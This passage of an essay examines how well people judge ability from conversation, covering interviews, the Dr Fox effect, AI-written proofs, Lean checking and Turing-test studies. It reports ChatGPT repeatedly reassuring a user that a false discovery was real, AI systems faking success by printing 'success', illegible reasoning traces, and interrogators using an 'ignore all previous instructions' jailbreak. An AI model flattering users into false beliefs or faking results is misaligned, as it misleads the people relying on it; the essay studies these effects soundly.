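The evidence for sensemaking is stronger than the evidence for dilution. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26), so the interviews did not measurably reduce accuracy. Earlier GPA predicted the interviewees' semester GPAs less well in this experiment, with a correlation of only 0.37, so there was less accuracy to lose. Both experiments also used very few interviewees,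 with seven semester GPAs to predict in the first and eight in the second, so a couple of unusual students could have changed the correlations considerably. When the two experiments were pooled, interviews still reduced accuracy.

Viewers again made sense of random answers, though they had no control over the questions. The experimenters told them that half the interviews were random and asked which kind they had seen. The viewers recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews, but also took 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful. They could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but had a strong tendency to assume that the answers meant something. In a third experiment, 169 students read a description of the methods and ranked them by how much they would help with the predictions, and 57% ranked a random interview above no interview.

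### Job interviews

Employers face the same problem in interviews, with more at stake. Researchers measure a hiring method's validity by how strongly candidates' results correlate with their later job performance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, while in a structured one, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers by a fixed scheme.

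*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average validity of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of any method compared, and that of unstructured interviews at 0.19. In the earlier bet, someone using a structured interview would pick the better of two random candidates about 64% of the time, and someone using an unstructured one about 56%. Validity also varies a lot between workplaces. For structured interviews, it falls below 0.18 in an estimated one in ten settings, and for unstructured interviews, it falls below zero in about one in ten.

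Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's older estimates, from 1998, were higher, at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, partly because of a statistical correction. If a firm studies only people it chose by interview, their interview scores cover a narrow range, which makes the correlation look smaller than it would be among all applicants, so analysts adjust it upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had usually hired on other grounds, so the range was not much narrower and a large adjustment was wrong. Philip Bobko and colleagues have disputed several of these choices, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues have replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025). The exact figures may change, but the older estimates also put structured interviews well ahead.

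Dana and colleagues recount how the University of Texas Medical School at Houston accidentally tested its interviews in 1979, when the Texas legislature made it take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Through their training and one further year, they did about as well as the students the school had first chosen, in both clinical work and examinations.

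Interviews also make employers surer of themselves. Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, asked people who make hiring decisions to predict candidates' job performance. Those who saw information from an unstructured interview as well as standardised test results were more overconfident than those who saw only the test results. Kausel, who once worked in retail, recalled in Scientific American that managers there might ask one candidate about favourite celebrities and another about a favourite colour. Candidates who answer different questions are hard to compare, even if the questions are good.

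### Talk without content

In a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They called him "Dr Myron L. Fox" and gave him an impressive false biography. Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as an hour of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. Three audiences totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, found it clear and stimulating, and nobody realised that it was nonsense.

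The experiment had no comparison lecture with real content, so it could not show whether the audiences would have preferred one. Ware and Reed Williams added that comparison in 1975 by varying the amount of content in a lecture and how "seductive" (lively and engaging) the delivery was. After watching, 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. As Discover reports, students gave the seductive lectures higher ratings, and they rated lectures with more content above those with less only when the delivery was dull. But students also learnt more from the seductive lectures, so preferring lively speakers is not simply a mistake.

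A later replication changes what the original experiment means. Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* describes the 1973 hypothesis as the idea that an impressive lecturer can leave students satisfied that they have learnt something, even from meaningless content. In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students, who also rated the lecture favourably. But the researchers also asked them directly whether they had learnt anything, which the original questionnaire had not done, and most did not think so. An audience can therefore enjoy a talk and praise the speaker without believing that it has learnt much. Treating chatbot users' satisfaction as a measure of capability risks the same confusion.

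A single meaningless equation can also make research look better. Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) describes an experiment with 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and experience reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and rated the quality of the research. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation that made no sense there. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine showed no such effect, presumably because they were less in awe of equations or noticed that this one did not belong.

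Eriksson tested only one equation and two abstracts, and a rating given in a minute or two online may not reflect how researchers treat papers they need for their work. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson, also in 2012, found that papers in ecology and evolution received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page of the main text. Biologists may therefore avoid reading equations even if they admire them.

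In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate statements shown with no author and almost no context. They took sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from websites that string together impressive words at random. In the first of four studies, about 280 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, and roughly a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. Students who did worse on reasoning problems tended to give higher ratings. Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Slovakia and Romania.

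The average of 2.6 is less damning than it looks, because four of the five possible answers rate the sentence as at least somewhat profound, so an unsure or polite student would easily end up above 1. Craig Dalton raised a more basic objection in 2016, that a reader may find real meaning in a sentence even if a computer produced it by chance. Pennycook and colleagues replied that this does not make the sentence itself any less empty. Their reply matters more for judging a speaker's ability, because an insight supplied by the reader is not evidence of the speaker's intelligence. The later studies also included well-known motivational sayings and compared how each person rated the two kinds of sentence, to separate poor discrimination from a tendency to rate everything highly.

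### Why obscurity can impress

Obscure writing sometimes makes its author seem more competent and sometimes less. Armstrong took passages from management journals and rewrote them to be easier or harder to read without changing their content. The 32 academics who rated them thought the harder versions showed more competent research. Daniel Oppenheimer found the opposite in 2006. When he replaced simple words in students' essays with longer ones, readers judged the authors less intelligent.

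The anthropologist Dan Sperber suggests what could explain both results in *The Guru Effect* (2010). In his account, people ordinarily assume that what others say is worth the effort of understanding. If a stranger writes obscurely, readers soon conclude that he writes badly. But if they already trust the author, they assume that a difficult passage must repay the effort and that its content must therefore be important. They then look for an interpretation good enough to justify that assumption. If they find one, they credit the author with it, although they may have done most of the thinking themselves. If they find none, they may conclude that the passage is too deep for them. In both cases the author's reputation grows, and readers interpret the next obscure passage even more generously.

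Groups make the effect stronger. Admirers of the same thinker take one another's respect as further evidence that the work is profound, and those who have spent years on it are reluctant to decide that it was empty. Goldman's analysis of agreement implies that this evidence is weak if the admirers merely follow one another. Sperber does not regard the readers as simply foolish, because a physics student who accepts a half-understood statement about quantum mechanics from a good teacher reasons in much the same way and is usually right to do so.

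Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues tested part of this account in 2022, in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless passages attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. 76% of people rated the scientist's passage at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. The experiment confirms that people find nonsense more credible when it comes from a source they trust. It did not compare obscure passages with clear ones, so it doesn't show whether obscurity adds to this effect.

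### How much of this applies to AI

Sensemaking should carry over to AI, because it is a habit of the person judging. Carnegie Mellon students formed coherent impressions of people whose answers were determined by a rule based on letters of the alphabet, and a chatbot's replies are far more coherent than those answers. A user can explain away an odd reply as a joke, a simplification or a subtle point, much as the panel explained why the candidate who arrived late was calm. Overconfidence probably carries over too, since chatbot users rarely learn how accurate their impressions were.

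Dilution can only affect someone who already has good information, so it doesn't affect a person who relies on conversation alone. But suppose a manager knows that one model handled 80% of the firm's past cases correctly and another 65%, and he picks the weaker one because it was more impressive in a chat. He has made the same mistake as an interviewer who lowers a good student's predicted grades because the student seemed vague.

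Fluency and vocabulary are probably much worse guides to ability in AI than in people. People differ a great deal in how clearly they speak and how many words they know, which is why Heine's best judges could use articulation and vocabulary. But almost every current chatbot writes grammatical prose with an enormous vocabulary, and in a spoken conversation, speech software supplies its clear articulation. A judge who reacts to these qualities as she would in a person will overrate weak models and learn little about which model is stronger. The content of the replies can still help her if she knows the subject.

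People can also guess at abilities they have not seen in someone, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Among the men in Driebe and colleagues' videos, a single general factor accounted for 37% of the variation across the eight tests, so a man who did well on one test was likely to do fairly well on the others. The same guess is riskier with a language model, whose abilities are often more uneven.

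A user can ask a chatbot to do the task she cares about, such as explaining a contract, which gives her more direct evidence of ability than most interviews provide. A student's answers about her study habits, for example, are only indirect evidence about her grades. Asking the chatbot to do the task is closer to a job knowledge test or a work sample, for which Sackett and colleagues estimate validities of 0.40 and 0.33. But an employer who sets such a test knows how to mark it, and a user who cannot mark the chatbot's explanation is in much the same position as Dr Fox's audiences, who did not find him out despite having half an hour to ask questions.

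Sperber's explanation probably applies to AI more because of models' reputations than because of obscure prose, since chatbots usually write clearly. A user who has heard that a model solves famous problems has good reason to trust it, as a student has good reason to trust a good teacher. If she then cannot follow one of its replies, she may take this as a sign of superior ability, even if the model has made a mistake.

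## How does confusion at a more capable speaker differ from confusion at nonsense?

A judge may be unable to follow a chatbot's reply because she does not yet know enough to understand it, or because it has no meaning. A third possibility is that the reply is partly sound but wrong as a whole, like a proof in which one of twenty steps fails.

Suppose a woman inherits a flat that her aunt used to rent out, and she asks a chatbot how much tax she will owe if she sells it. The reply relies on something called a "stepped-up basis", a real rule in American tax law under which the flat's value when the aunt died replaces the price the aunt paid. A made-up phrase would have looked just as plausible to her. If the flat is in Melbourne, the chatbot may have explained the rule correctly and still given the wrong answer, because Australia generally counts the gain on a rented flat from when the aunt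 bought it.

Confusion at a more capable speaker feels much the same as confusion at nonsense, because the feeling depends on the reader's knowledge as much as on the text. Readers get confused when they can't define the terms or see why one sentence follows from another. A genuine paper in algebraic geometry would confuse most people, and so would a fake one with the same vocabulary. Nonsense is even harder to recognise in a reply that is partly sound, because understanding some of it encourages readers to blame themselves for not understanding the rest.

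### How far confusion should change a judge's mind

A judge's confusion is only weak evidence that a speaker is talking nonsense, as some invented figures show. Suppose that on a certain subject a capable speaker confuses the judge 60% of the time, while someone talking nonsense confuses her 80% of the time. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, becoming confused should lower her odds that the speaker is capable from even to 3 to 4 (the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8), which reduces the probability from 50% to 43%. Ten more confusing passages would add little evidence, because the same gaps in her knowledge would probably cause the confusion each time.

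Confusion is stronger evidence against a speaker's capability when capable speakers rarely confuse the judge. If capable speakers on the subject confused her only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give a 6% chance that this speaker was capable. A judge therefore has more reason to suspect a confusing reply about her own trade than one about quantum field theory.

Now suppose the confusing passage has five yes-or-no consequences that she can check. A capable speaker gets each one right 90% of the time, and someone talking nonsense gets each one right 50% of the time, by chance. If all five are right, her odds that the speaker is capable rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 18.9. They go from 0.75 to about 14, which raises the probability from 43% to about 93%. If four are right and one is wrong, the probability rises only to 61%.

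Multiplying the factors assumes that the five checks are independent, meaning that once she knows which kind of speaker she is dealing with, she can't use the result of one check to predict the others. Five dates from the same encyclopaedia article are not independent, because a speaker who has copied the article will get them all right. In the worst case the five amount to a single check, and the probability rises only to 57%. It also rises only to 57% if the checks are independent but so easy that a speaker with no grasp of the subject passes each one 80% of the time.

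The partly sound passage weakens the result further. Suppose the judge starts with all three explanations equally likely, and a partly sound speaker confuses her and passes checks at rates between those of the other two speakers.

| Explanation | Chance of confusing her | Chance of passing each check | Probability after confusion and five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning beyond her knowledge | 60% | 90% | 58% |
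| Partly sound, wrong as a whole | 70% | 80% | 38% |
| No meaning | 80% | 50% | 4% |

The checks have almost ruled out nonsense, but they are much weaker evidence that the passage is right. If they cover only the sound parts, a partly sound speaker also passes each one 90% of the time. The probability that the passage is right then falls to 45%, and more checks of the same kind can never make it more likely to be right than partly sound. The heir could confirm that stepped-up basis exists, that American heirs use it and that the chatbot has defined it properly, without learning that the rule does not apply in Melbourne.

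### Questions and restatements

A speaker who understands a subject can usually make a listener less confused by defining a term, giving an example or explaining the idea more simply. Someone talking nonsense tends to explain undefined terms with more undefined terms.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve certain optimisation problems even approximately. When OpenAI released an AI-written proof in October 2026, she compared it to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", according to *The Mathocalypse* by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). She complained of unclear passages and irrelevant citations, and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two properties of a central part of the construction,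 it gave sensible ones by combining claims from all over the paper. Four weeks later she was due to give a two-hour talk on the proof, which Aaronson advertised on his blog in *Podcast about the Topic*. The proof had also passed a computer check, so the mathematics was correct, even though the paper was very badly written and had seemed like madness to a leading expert.

People can feel less confused without understanding more. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people treat a sense of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough, so anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can make them stop before they find the flaws. Genuine understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and produce new explanations. A conspiracy theory can imitate all of this, and its inventor has an advantage over an honest teacher because the theory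 doesn't have to fit the facts. Nie (2024) similarly argues in *The dark side of clarity* that the experience of clarity can itself cause a person to believe something, sometimes to their harm.

If Nguyen is right, a judge should put little weight on her relief when a chatbot's explanation finally "clicks". She has better evidence if she can now work out something new and her answer proves correct. The heir, for example, might calculate the tax on a second flat and compare her figure with one from the tax office. This is a stronger test than whether she could explain the rule to a friend, since believers in a conspiracy theory can explain it fluently to their friends.

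The opposite objection is that a capable speaker may be unable to make the judge understand, as in the case Arbital calls strong uncontainability. The eleventh-century household could have questioned an engineer for a week without understanding why an air conditioner works. If a judge is still confused after many questions, that is some evidence against the speaker, but it is weaker the further the subject is from anything she knows.

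A judge can also compare restatements of the same passage. If the passage has a definite meaning, two statements of it in different words should have the same consequences, and a large contradiction between them suggests that it had little meaning. A much shorter version that still makes the same argument is particularly good evidence of meaning. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A few weeks after its release, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Most of the difficulty of reading the proof had therefore come from its presentation rather than the depth of the idea.

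Agreement between restatements can mislead if the model is repeating an error it has learnt, but disagreement can also mislead. OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a written paper and a version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs, so a judge who took the mismatch as a sign of nonsense could have been wrong.

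### Checkable parts and other readers

Experts often check a consequence of an argument before they try to follow it. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 100-page claimed proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Aaronson bet his house that it was wrong after only glancing over it, according to MIT News' *P vs. NP*. Readers soon pointed out that the argument seemed to apply to certain problems that computers can solve quickly. It would then also have shown that those problems are hard, so readers could tell that something was wrong without understanding all 100 pages. Deolalikar had drawn on genuine results from logic and statistical physics, and a reader who checked only those would have become more confident in the proof.

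This kind of check can also make a capable speaker look incapable. A brilliant lecturer may get dates wrong, and a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still reason well about contract law. The 10% failure rate for capable speakers in the calculation above allows for such slips, but it is realistic only if the checks test the ability being judged.

Other readers can help if they know more than the judge and reach their opinions separately. The guru effect shows that admirers who take their cue from one another don't help. Even a well-placed expert can miss an error in a long argument. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo appeared. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report that Brian Conrad of Stanford,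 who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought the proof credible and free of major gaps. Within days, several people had used AI to identify possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Masullo had described the draft as unfit for submission, and he may still repair it.

In some fields, informed readers never agree on whether a text makes sense. In 1932, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that logical analysis could expose meaningless sentences, and his examples included Martin Heidegger's "The nothing itself nothings", as The Point recounts. Philosophers still disagree about whether Heidegger was talking nonsense. Persistent disagreement among experts may mean that a text is empty or that the experts have different standards of sense, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

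### Cohen's negation test

In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to say what makes a text nonsense, whoever wrote it. Harry Frankfurt had defined bullshit by the speaker's state of mind, as talk from someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Cohen was interested in a kind that an honest person can produce without realising it, which he called "unclarifiable unclarity". Such a text is obscure, and any attempt to clarify it produces something readers would no longer recognise as a version of the original. A judge can apply this definition to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot cares about truth.

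Cohen declined to define "clear", but he offered a test for unclarity, which he credited to Arthur J. Brown. The test is to add "not" to a statement, or remove it if it is already there. If the result is as plausible as the original, the statement is unclear. Cohen reasoned that someone who would react the same way to a claim and its denial has not grasped what the claim asserts. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", a computer-generated sentence from Pennycook's experiments, does badly on this test. So would much of the physicist Alan Sokal's hoax article about quantum gravity, which a cultural studies journal published in 1996, believing it was serious.

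Whether a reader can tell a claim from its negation depends heavily on how well she knows the subject. A novice who is told that the permanent of a matrix has no small algebraic circuits, and then that it does, will probably find both claims equally plausible. A complexity theorist would accept the first and be astonished by the second. The novice's indifference shows only that she hasn't understood the claim, which she already knew. To learn something about the text, she needs an expert's reaction.

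Cohen claims only that failing the test is sufficient for unclarity, so a text that passes may still be nonsense. He adds that the test does not detect other faults, such as terrible logic or disregard for evidence. It therefore doesn't help with the partly sound passage. "You owe no tax on your aunt's gain" and "You owe tax on your aunt's gain" are both clear and mean opposite things to the heir, but she still doesn't know which is true.

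According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen could not rest his account on the word "clear" while leaving it undefined, and asked how unclear a text must be to count as bullshit. Cohen had accepted that readers with different background beliefs would apply different standards, and thought some of them would be wrong. He also worried that his account would condemn good poetry, which may be impossible to clarify, so he added that bullshit must also lack suggestiveness, meaning the power to stimulate worthwhile thought. But as Dalton's objection to Pennycook implies, even a random sentence may stimulate such thought in some readers.

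### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever used one so early. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later told Wired that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

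Nobody could ask AlphaGo to explain or restate its reasons, and the expert spectators did not at first agree about the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, was baffled too, but soon came to find it beautiful. AlphaGo then won the game, which was evidence that anyone could understand. A win does not prove that each move was good, since a strong player can win despite a mistake, but commentators could also follow the later play and see how the stone became useful.

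The fourth game shows why this evidence was necessary. After Lee's brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo played a series of moves that again looked like mistakes to the commentators. This time they were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, said the program went wrong at move 79 but detected the problem only at about move 87. AlphaGo's moves had seemed senseless to experts in both the second and fourth games, but that impression was correct only in the fourth. The experts also knew by then that AlphaGo was extremely strong. Anyone who gave it the benefit of the doubt in the fourth game because of move 37 would have been misled.

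### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

The mathematicians who received two AI-written proofs on 23 November 2026 had a far more reliable check than the outcome of a game. Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI proved it a few hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many experts had seen the problem as a step toward resolving P versus NP.

The conjecture concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. For a matrix with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger matrices have many more products to add up, and a 13 × 13 matrix has over six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Some methods compute the determinant without calculating every product. Valiant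 conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, although the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs.

An algebraic circuit is a sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree and number of circuit steps both grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP contains sums of these polynomials over every way of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1, and such a sum may have exponentially many terms. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so a proof that it lies outside VP would separate the two classes.

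Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs at least about

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps, where *c* is some positive constant. A polynomial bound such as *n*ᵏ is the same as 2^(*k* log *n*). The exponent in Anthropic's result is larger than log *n* by a factor of *c* (log *n*)^(1/3), which grows without limit and so eventually exceeds any fixed *k*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is enough for the same reason.

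Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, accepted both proofs a day later because each came with a version in Lean, which he thought certified them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require. He did not claim to have followed the proofs, and introduced his remarks on their methods with "From what little I understand so far".

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which applies basic logical rules to each step and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

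With five yes-or-no questions, the judge in the earlier calculation tested only a few consequences, so she could miss an error elsewhere in the argument. Lean checks every step, so it would catch an error in any of them. Anthropic could therefore admit in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof" without giving experts much reason to doubt the proof.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that Lean verifies only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about, but that is a much smaller job than reading the proof. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month with 17 million lines of Lean, and the reviewers first confirmed that the theorem matched a definition that experts had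 already examined. A person who could never follow the argument can therefore be almost certain that it is right. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

Readers have begun to understand the VP ≠ VNP proof. Lance Fortnow outlined its structure within a day in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof uses a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one, and the other is settled by diagonalisation, the method of building something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson called diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". But Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, told Globes in *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose, and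 compared them to the "alien" moves of Go programs. Informed readers agreed that the proof was correct, but differed in how strange they found it.

How a proof is written was once a useful guide to its quality. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too and would stress the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal". He was worried about wrong arguments that look convincing. Correct proofs can also be hard to read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof to be correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

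### Breakthroughs that were not real

In 2025 some chatbot users became convinced that they had made great scientific discoveries. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one of them, Allan Brooks, in the New York Times that August. Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He finally stopped believing in it after describing it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

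Brooks saw several signs that usually suggest a capable speaker. ChatGPT answered his questions, so his confusion kept shrinking, much as Nguyen's account would predict. It restated the theory consistently because each reply built on the ones before it. The theory also seemed to pass checks, since ChatGPT reported that its computer simulations had worked, but Brooks was relying on the system he was trying to test. Tao has warned that AI systems "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal", and one easy way to cheat is to write a program that prints "success". The only check from outside the conversation was Gemini's verdict, which changed his mind.

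Brooks should also have started from much lower than even odds. Suppose one such theory in 1,000 is right. Confusion followed by five independent correct checks, which raised the judge's estimate to 93% earlier, would then raise it only to 1.4%. In a September 2025 LessWrong post to people in Brooks's position, the user eggsyntax argued likewise that far more of them had fooled themselves than had discovered anything. The post recommended that even those who felt certain test their idea by presenting it to a different model in a new conversation.

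Models have since made many real discoveries, which makes some claims more likely to be true, but people still have to tell which ones are. Like Brooks, Alpöge talked at length with a chatbot that went beyond what he could follow, and he ended up with a startling mathematical claim from his work on the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense", and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the material he released "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge was a professional mathematician who had chosen the approach himself, which was a good reason to take him more seriously, but other people were convinced because Lean accepted the proof.

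### Unreadable working

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some of it is very hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, mixed languages mid-calculation. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research published working in which OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where their ordinary meanings made no sense. The final answers were usually in normal prose.

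The illegible parts of a reasoning model's working could be a private shorthand that readers have not learnt, or a meaningless by-product of training. Removing them seems a good test, because losing text that does nothing should not affect the model's performance. In a 2025 study of 14 reasoning models, the researcher Arun Jose made the model QwQ answer from only the legible parts of its working, and its accuracy fell by 53%. DeepSeek's developers had found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they rewarded a model for keeping to one language, its working became easier to read but its performance dropped slightly.

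The fall in accuracy shows that the unreadable text was useful to the model, but not that it had a meaning. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens allow more computation whatever their content. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that models with suitable training could use rows of dots to solve problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. In 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained models on mazes paired with working from different mazes, and these models did about as well as models trained on the correct working. Cutting out parts of the text could also lower accuracy simply because what remains is unlike anything in the model's training data.

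A passage can therefore be nonsense to every possible reader and still come from a capable system. Jose also ran the same questions many times and found no correlation between how legible the working was and whether the answer was right, so a judge who trusted only the answers with readable working would not have ended up with a higher share of correct ones.

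## How closely do impressions of a chatbot match what it can do?

In experiments, people's impressions of a chatbot have only loosely matched its capability. The match varied with what they had to judge: whether the system was human, whether one of its answers was right, how intelligent it seemed after a few short tasks, or how much time it had saved them.

### Seeming human

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in 1966. The program had no knowledge of any subject. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the user's words into a reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA took the word between "you" and "me" and answered "What makes you think I hate you?" If the sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier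 remark.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can sound sensible while knowing almost nothing about the world. In his example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The interviewers at Carnegie Mellon similarly made sense of answers that followed a rule about letters.

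Some reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might one day treat hundreds of patients an hour. The tendency to credit simple programs with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect. But these stories are anecdotes, and the secretary may have wanted privacy without believing that the program understood her, as people do when they write in a diary.

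Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen included the sixty-year-old ELIZA as a comparison when they ran Turing's game with modern language models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports the first experiments, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) adds a longer one. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the person. The interrogators were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A typical game contained only eight messages.

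The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave the model the persona of a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
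| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

How human a chatbot seems is not a reliable measure of its capability. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o could translate, write working code and explain a contract, and ELIZA can do none of these things. ELIZA's lack of ability helped it seem human, because some interrogators chose it for not behaving as they expected an AI to behave. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

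GPT-4.5 did twice as well with the persona as without it, although the model was no more capable. As part of the persona, Jones and Bergen told the model to keep its replies very short and not to have "expansive world knowledge", a milder version of the deliberate arithmetical mistakes Turing had imagined. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by showing how much they knew.

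Interrogators had good reason to treat knowledge as a sign of a machine, because their verdicts tended to be most accurate when they cited a witness's ignorance, for example of something any AI should know, or how the witness handled questions. Most relied on other things, and the reason they gave most often was the witness's style of language. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few interrogators did either. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them.

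The researchers repeated the experiment with 205 people and extended the games from five minutes to 15. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 passed for the human in 59% of games with the same persona, and Llama 3.1 in 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time did not help people detect the language models.

Jones and Bergen read the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This matters to anyone worried about fraud or fake friends online. It is also a nontrivial capability, because the model competes against a real person in every game and has to seem more human than half of its opponents. But interrogators judge the model against their idea of how humans and machines behave, which explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real humans at seeming human. Jones and Bergen suggest that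 the human participants might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

### Judging a single answer

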